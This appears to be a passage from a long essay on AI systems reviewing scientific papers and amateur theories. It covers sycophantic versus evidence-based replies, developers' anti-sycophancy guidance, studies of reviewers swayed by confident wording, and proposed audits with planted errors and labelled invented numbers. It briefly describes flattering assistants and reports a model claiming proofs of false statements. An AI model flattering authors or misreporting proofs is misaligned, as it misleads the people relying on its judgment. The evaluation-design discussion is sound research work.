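Estimating the chance that a theory is right is the hardest part, because nobody knows how often the theories people bring to chatbots are right. *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It's Wrong*, a post on the physics blog 4 gravitons, argues that amateurs who send their work to the wrong specialist show that they don't know the field. A chatbot can't use that sign, since people ask it about everything. A rough figure such as "less than 1 in 1,000" is still more useful to the author than "promising" or "speculative".

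### One theory, three replies

In an invented example, a retired surveyor tells an assistant that Newton was slightly wrong about "gravaty". Under Newton's law, the Sun's pull weakens with the square of the distance. The surveyor thinks the exponent is 2.1 instead of 2, and that this explains why so few planets orbit far from the Sun. The message also misspells Kepler as "Keplar", and the units on the two sides of its main equation don't match because it keeps Newton's constant *G*, whose units fit only an exponent of 2.

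A dismissive assistant might point to the misspelling of Kepler and the unbalanced units in an equation, and tell the surveyor to read a textbook before correcting Newton. The theory is wrong, but not because of these errors. The surveyor can have another chatbot fix both in a minute, and will then reasonably believe that the theory has survived its review.

A flattering assistant might call the idea bold, compare the surveyor to Einstein, fix the units and offer to format the paper for arXiv. The corrections would all be accurate, but the surveyor would end up with a more professional-looking paper whose claim was still false.

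A good reply could read:

> You're proposing that the Sun's pull weakens with distance to the power 2.1 instead of 2. The main problem is Jupiter's year. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, so under your law its year would last 5.2^1.55, or about 12.9, Earth years. Astronomers observe 11.86, so the power can't be 2.1. The units in your equation don't match, but you can fix that by multiplying Newton's formula by (*r*₀/*r*)^0.1, where *r*₀ is Earth's distance from the Sun. I assumed this correction in my calculation and treated the orbits as circles. You also have a few misspellings, such as "Keplar". I haven't checked your explanation for the lack of distant planets or searched for earlier work. I'd put the chance that the power is 2.1 at less than one in a million. A power much closer to 2 would pass this rough check, but even 2.01 would make Jupiter's year about five weeks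 too long. You can test any power *n* on a calculator by raising 5.2 to the power (*n* + 1)/2 and comparing the result with 11.86.

This reply is firmer than the dismissive one because its reason would still hold if the surveyor fixed the spelling. It is also kinder because it addresses the idea seriously, with a calculation, and doesn't comment on the surveyor's abilities.

The surveyor may well argue back, and the assistant then has to distinguish new evidence from insistence. Suppose the surveyor objects that the check is circular because astronomers work out Jupiter's distance by assuming Newton's law. This is a valid kind of objection, and the assistant should answer it by explaining that radio signals to spacecraft near Jupiter measure the distance directly. If the surveyor finds a mistake in the 12.9 figure, the assistant should correct it and revise the estimate. But if the surveyor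 only replies that experts laughed at Wegener too, the assistant should keep its estimate, however many times the surveyor repeats the point.

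## Instructing and testing an AI reviewer

People who build or use an AI reviewer can tell it to judge the argument and ignore typos. The companies that make the models already give them general instructions like this, and a conference or journal can add its own.

### What developers ask of their models

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it wants the confidence of its model Claude to match the evidence, even where that means contradicting official scientific bodies. It wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and to "engage critically with speculative ideas rather than giving empty validation". Anthropic also considers it dishonest to placate someone with a deliberately vague answer.

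A model that follows this instruction won't reject an outsider's claim merely because specialists would. But specialists' doubts are evidence too, so the model will usually think an unconventional claim unlikely and should tell the author so. Under the document, Claude may also explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the assumption clear. That permission is harder to apply when someone asks for help typesetting a new theory of gravity. They may well take the help as approval, so the model should probably volunteer its doubts.

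OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, which OpenAI describes as its formal framework for model behavior in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the 2025 version, including "Don't be sycophantic", "Express uncertainty" and "Assume an objective point of view". OpenAI keeps revising the document, so the current wording may differ.

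These statements describe what the companies want, and models don't always comply. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call the Model Spec a "north star" and present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Claude Opus 4.6 claimed to prove more than 95% of the false research statements. That behavior is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's aims, though it is partly due to lack of ability.

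### Why a stricter prompt isn't enough

Li and colleagues tested a more specific instruction in their experiment on rewritten papers. They used both an ordinary conference prompt and a strict one that required concrete evidence for high ratings and told the reviewer not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment.

The strict prompt made the reviewers harsher. The average score fell by 1.36 points, from 6.30 to 4.93, though the size of the drop depended on the model (2.2 points for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 0.7 for GPT-5.5). The ranking of the papers stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two prompts, so a conference that accepts its top quarter would have chosen mostly the same papers. The reviewers' sensitivity to wording didn't fall:

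| What the rewrite changed | Gap between favourable and unfavourable versions, ordinary prompt | Same gap, strict prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emphasis on quantitative results | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Assertiveness about claims and novelty | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Breadth of the stated scope | 0.42 | 0.43 |

Two of the gaps grew, though that may be chance. Li and colleagues conclude only that strictness had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but there is no sign that the instruction helped.

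One likely reason is that the models score confident wording as substance rather than presentation. When a rewrite changed a paper's overall score, the soundness and contribution scores tended to move with it, while the presentation score mostly didn't. A reviewer that mistakes assertive prose for strong evidence can follow an instruction to ignore presentation and still score the assertive paper higher.

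Macharla Vasu and colleagues varied the prompt differently, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 126 papers. Under their standard prompt, the model scored the confident version higher nine times as often as the hedged one. Under two shorter prompts, which left out the review criteria and other guidance, the ratios were 8.8 and 7.4. The bias therefore wasn't an accident of one prompt, but none of them included an instruction to disregard wording, so a different prompt might still remove it.

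Prompts help when they name a task instead of an attitude. The two older models Alharbi tested found nearly twice as many planted errors when told to cross-check numbers, figures and text, and DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted far fewer false theorems when told to check the statement first. *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (Hullman, 2026) cites earlier studies that also found AI reviewers better at spotting flaws when their instructions were more specific. An instruction like "recompute the p-value in Table 2" is therefore more promising than "be fair to unusual claims".

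### Changing the procedure

An editor can also change what the reviewer sees and what it has to produce. The measures below are ordered roughly from the least effort to the most.

**Removing the author's identity** keeps an AI reviewer from seeing an affiliation and reacting to it. Li and colleagues had a model delete names, affiliations, acknowledgements and identifying links, then used a program to confirm that nothing else had changed and inspected the results by hand. The average benefit is probably small, since the measured affiliation effects were mostly small, but removal also takes little effort. A model may still recognise the work of well-known groups. Anonymity also hides any record of fabrication from the reviewer, so the editor should keep the name and ask for raw data where the record justifies it.

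One safeguard is to correct the language of every paper before the review, not only those that look careless, so that the reviewer has no typos to penalise. But a model asked to tidy a paper may also change its content, as happened in some of the rewrites that Baumann and colleagues tested. Even a spelling correction can change the science, for example if a model changes "hypotention" to "hypertension" when the author meant "hypotension".

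The corrector should fix only spelling, grammar and punctuation, leave hedges such as "may" and "suggests" unchanged, and give the author a list of changes to approve. A program can check that citations, labels, equations and code still match the original. Li and colleagues used one that sent violations back for repair and discarded versions that still failed. Correcting the language removes any evidence the typos contained, but that evidence was weak.

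**An AI reviewer should look for errors in one pass and judge soundness in another.** The first pass lists everything that needs correcting. The second gets the corrected paper and the list of local and decisive errors, without the superficial ones, and assesses whether the main claim holds.

Asking for separate marks within a single review takes about half the computing time of two passes, but in Macharla Vasu and colleagues' experiment, confident wording still raised the marks for soundness, significance and evidence. A second pass that reads the author's prose would probably have the same weakness. Giving the second pass a plain list of the paper's claims, methods and results instead might avoid this, but the list could omit an important qualification, so the author should confirm it.

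**An AI reviewer should be required to state what depends on each error it reports.** For example, it might write, "The text gives the average age as 41, but the average in the data is 44. No later calculation uses this number." The reviewer then has to consider the consequences of an error before criticizing it, and the editor can check the answer. This addresses the most frequent complaint from scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, which was about criticisms that were factually right but misjudged in severity. A model can also invent a dependency, so it should supply the corrected calculation or the step that fails for any error it calls decisive. This adds considerable work if many later results have to be recomputed.

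The studies discussed so far offer no direct experimental support for separate passes, for statements of dependence, or for language correction as a way to change verdicts on papers full of typos. All three are sensible designs that researchers should test.

**The editor should run the review several times** and average the scores to reduce random variation. At AAAI's cost of less than a dollar a paper, five reviews are affordable. But if the AI reviewer detects swapped group labels in only one of the five, the average score may barely move, although the paper is wrong. The editor should therefore collect every error reported in any of the five reviews and have someone verify each one that might be decisive.

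Repeating a review won't remove a bias that all the reviews share, and switching models helps only somewhat. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar the reviews of each paper were in wording and content, on a scale where 1 means identical. AI reviews scored 0.88 and human ones 0.81. Baumann and colleagues treat this as a loss of diversity, though some of the similarity could be harmless, since two good reviewers who find the same fatal error should write similar reports. But they also found the same stock questions in AI reviews of very different papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

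**Disagreements should go to a person.** A specialist should examine the paper when two AI reviews differ on whether an error is decisive, or when no review has managed to check a central step. Specialists should also see a random sample of the papers on which the reviews agree, because reviews can agree when they share a blind spot. This is by far the most expensive measure, and it fails if the specialist defers to the AI. Hullman cites evidence that people rely too much on AI output when they lack the time or expertise to verify it. Showing the specialist the disputed step before the AI reviews' opinions of it may help.

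NeurIPS designed a trial for 2026 that could show how much such deference matters. According to Baumann and colleagues, it randomly assigns reviewers to work alone, with open-ended help from a language model, or with structured help. Senior committee members then rate the reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

### An audit with planted errors

Whatever procedure an editor chooses, the way to find out whether it works is to give it papers with known faults. Suppose the editor takes 50 sound papers and makes two altered copies of each. One copy has 20 added typos. The other has one decisive error, such as swapped group labels. The AI reviewer scores every version in a separate session, with these invented results:

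| Version | Average score | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.0 | |
| With typos | 5.6 | −0.4 |
| With a decisive error | 5.5 | −0.5 |

This reviewer hardly distinguishes a paper with typos from a wrong one. If the acceptance threshold were 5.7, the average paper would be rejected with either kind of error. A reviewer that judged the argument would deduct almost nothing for the typos and several points for the swapped labels.

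The second row alone would have looked tolerable, and the third alone would have suggested that the reviewer notices serious errors. Comparing the rows, as in Dycke and Gurevych's design, reveals the problem.

The editor should also record whether each review points out the swapped labels, since a reviewer might point them out and still recommend acceptance, or lower the score for an unrelated reason. Another copy with both the typos and the decisive error would show whether the typos distract the reviewer from the error. For example, a system limited to five comments might use them all on spelling.

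### Do typos cost unconventional papers more?

A reviewer could pass that audit and still treat outsiders unfairly, if it forgives typos in a paper with a familiar conclusion and holds them against one with a surprising conclusion. To test for this, the editor adds the same typos to conventional and unconventional papers of equal soundness. Again, the numbers are invented:

| Main claim | Without typos | With typos | Drop |
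| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| Unconventional | 5.0 | 4.3 | 0.7 |

The extra penalty is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 points. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one thing (typos) depends on another (how unconventional the claim is). The one-point difference between the two clean papers might reflect a prejudice against surprising claims or a reasonable doubt about them, but it can't explain why typos lower one paper's score more than the other's.

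Finding equally sound papers is the hard part, and one solution is to write them in pairs. An invented study could report that people who took a daily nap remembered more words, and its twin could report the same design and numbers for people who hummed. In 1977, Mahoney similarly gave referees papers with identical methods but different results. Specialists should confirm that the twins are equally sound and that only one claim is surprising. In mathematics, the editor could use surprising theorems with machine-checked proofs.

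The right penalty for typos also depends on what the score measures. If the reviewer is scoring soundness, typos should not lower the score for either kind of claim. If it is estimating the chance that the claim is right, a small penalty may be legitimate, and penalties should be compared by their effect on the odds. Suppose typos lower a conventional claim from 80% to 70% and an unconventional one from 20% to 10%. Both fall by 10 percentage points, but the odds fall by a factor of 1.7 for the conventional claim and 2.25 for the unconventional one, so the reviewer has treated the same typos as stronger evidence against the unconventional claim. That would be right only if typos distinguished false claims from true ones better among unconventional claims, and there are no data on whether they do.

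None of the studies discussed here ran this test. The closest results concern the wording of ordinary papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the effect of confident wording on accepted and rejected papers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the confident version won in 44% of accepted papers and 37% of rejected ones, but with other models the difference went the other way, and the data didn't establish that the effect depended on whether a paper had been accepted. Li and colleagues likewise found that sensitivity to wording neither rose nor fell consistently with the human ratings of a paper. Both results are mildly reassuring, but a rejected machine learning paper doesn't necessarily make an unconventional claim, and reviewers may respond differently to typos than to hedged prose.

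### How many papers and how many runs

An extra penalty of half a point is easy to miss, because a model's scores vary even on identical text. Suppose the editor wants an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual .05 level. A standard approximation gives

papers in each group = 63 × (2*s*²/*r* + 0.25)

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the model's scores on identical text, and *r* is the number of reviews of each version. The 0.25 is the variance in the true effect of typos across papers, assuming a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured *s* as 0.48 for GPT-5.5 and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

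| Reviews of each version | Papers per group, GPT-5.5 | Total reviews | Papers per group, Gemini | Total reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 45 | 180 | 209 | 836 |
| 4 | 23 | 368 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 16 | 18 | 1,152 | 28 | 1,792 |

Running the reviewer repeatedly on each paper means a test needs fewer papers but more reviews, which is usually a good trade. Li and colleagues spent about $29,000 on their rewriting and some 42,000 reviews, or roughly 70 cents per review, so 1,024 reviews would cost around $700. Having specialists confirm that 209 pairs of papers are equally sound would cost far more. Extra runs eventually stop reducing the number of papers needed, because they can't remove the differences between papers.

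An editor who tested Gemini once on 45 papers per group would miss a real half-point penalty about three times in four, so failing to find a penalty would be weak evidence that none exists. Detecting a quarter-point penalty takes four times as many papers as detecting a half-point one.

It is also worth testing the audit on a reviewer that the editor has deliberately biased by telling it to penalise typos more heavily when the claim is surprising. If the audit misses that bias, it won't catch a subtler one. A pass applies only to the model and prompt tested, so a new version of either needs a new audit.

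### Choosing the checks is a policy decision

An audit can show that a reviewer does what its designers intended, but not whether they chose the right things to check. Hullman argues that this choice is a matter of policy, and in her statistics blog post on the "review death spiral" she calls checks built into the review process "policy levers". Authors put effort into whatever a reviewer rewards and take it away from work that no check measures, such as building better theories.

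Hullman distinguishes *integrity filters*, which test whether a paper is what it claims to be, from *epistemic filters*, which judge its scientific value from detectable features. An integrity filter might check whether the citations exist and whether the author's code reproduces the printed results. An epistemic filter might check whether the author registered the analysis in advance or whether the result survives changes in method. Hullman examined 23 recent papers on AI and scientific evaluation and found that they often shifted from the first kind to the second.

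The second kind is much less secure. An experiment may be too small to replicate a real effect, and repetitions that share a measurement error may reliably reproduce a false one. Copernicus's model of the solar system was simpler than its rival but at first less accurate, so a filter for accuracy would have counted against it.

Hullman also shows that the value of a check depends on the question. In a model fitted to psychology studies, knowing that a result was significant or had replicated helped a reviewer judge how large the true effect was relative to the noise, but didn't improve decisions about whether the effect ran in the reported direction.

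At a minimum, she wants the designers of each check to write down seven things. She gives the example of robustness to different analyses. Applied to typos, the form might read:

| What to specify | Typos as a reason to give a paper lower priority |
| --- | --- |
| What the check is meant to reveal | Whether the main claim follows from the evidence |
| What it measures | Superficial errors per page |
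| How it affects the decision | Papers with many errors wait longer for a full check |
| What has to be true for it to work | Careless writers also make more mistakes in their arguments |
| Where it fails | Second-language authors; wrong papers that a chatbot has polished |
| How people may misread it | Editors take "many errors" to mean "probably wrong" |
| How authors will adapt | They run the paper through a chatbot, and the measure stops working |

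The case for the check looks weak when the table is filled in this way. The retraction and data-sharing studies only weakly supported the assumption in the fourth row, and what the last row describes has already happened.

Baumann and colleagues would go further and keep AI systems from writing reviews until venues have tested them properly. They want evidence that a system resists manipulation, including plain rewriting, and finds errors without too many false alarms. They also want organisers to publish the prompts and model versions so that outsiders can audit them. Beyond these conditions, they would require the community's agreement, and they cite a survey in which 56% of ICLR 2025 reviewers did not support official AI reviews.

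They also report that average human scores predicted ICLR 2026 acceptances better than average AI scores did (0.82 versus 0.71, where 0.5 is chance). The comparison unfairly favors the human scores, because the committee could see them when it made its decisions.

Hullman agrees that AI reviewers need more rigorous testing but doesn't think they must resist gaming before they can be used. She argues that scientific quality can't be reduced to a fixed list of detectable features, so authors will be able to game any automated reviewer to some extent. She is probably right, and human referees can be gamed too. But an editor can still require that typos count against a paper much less than a broken argument does, even if the reviewer can be gamed.

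How much testing an AI reviewer needs should depend on how much its reviews can affect the decision. AAAI's unscored reviews, which people read alongside human ones, can do limited harm even if they put too much weight on spelling. A system that rejects papers without human review should pass both audits before it is used. An outsider rejected by one prejudiced referee can try another journal, but if both journals use the same model, the paper will face the same penalty twice.
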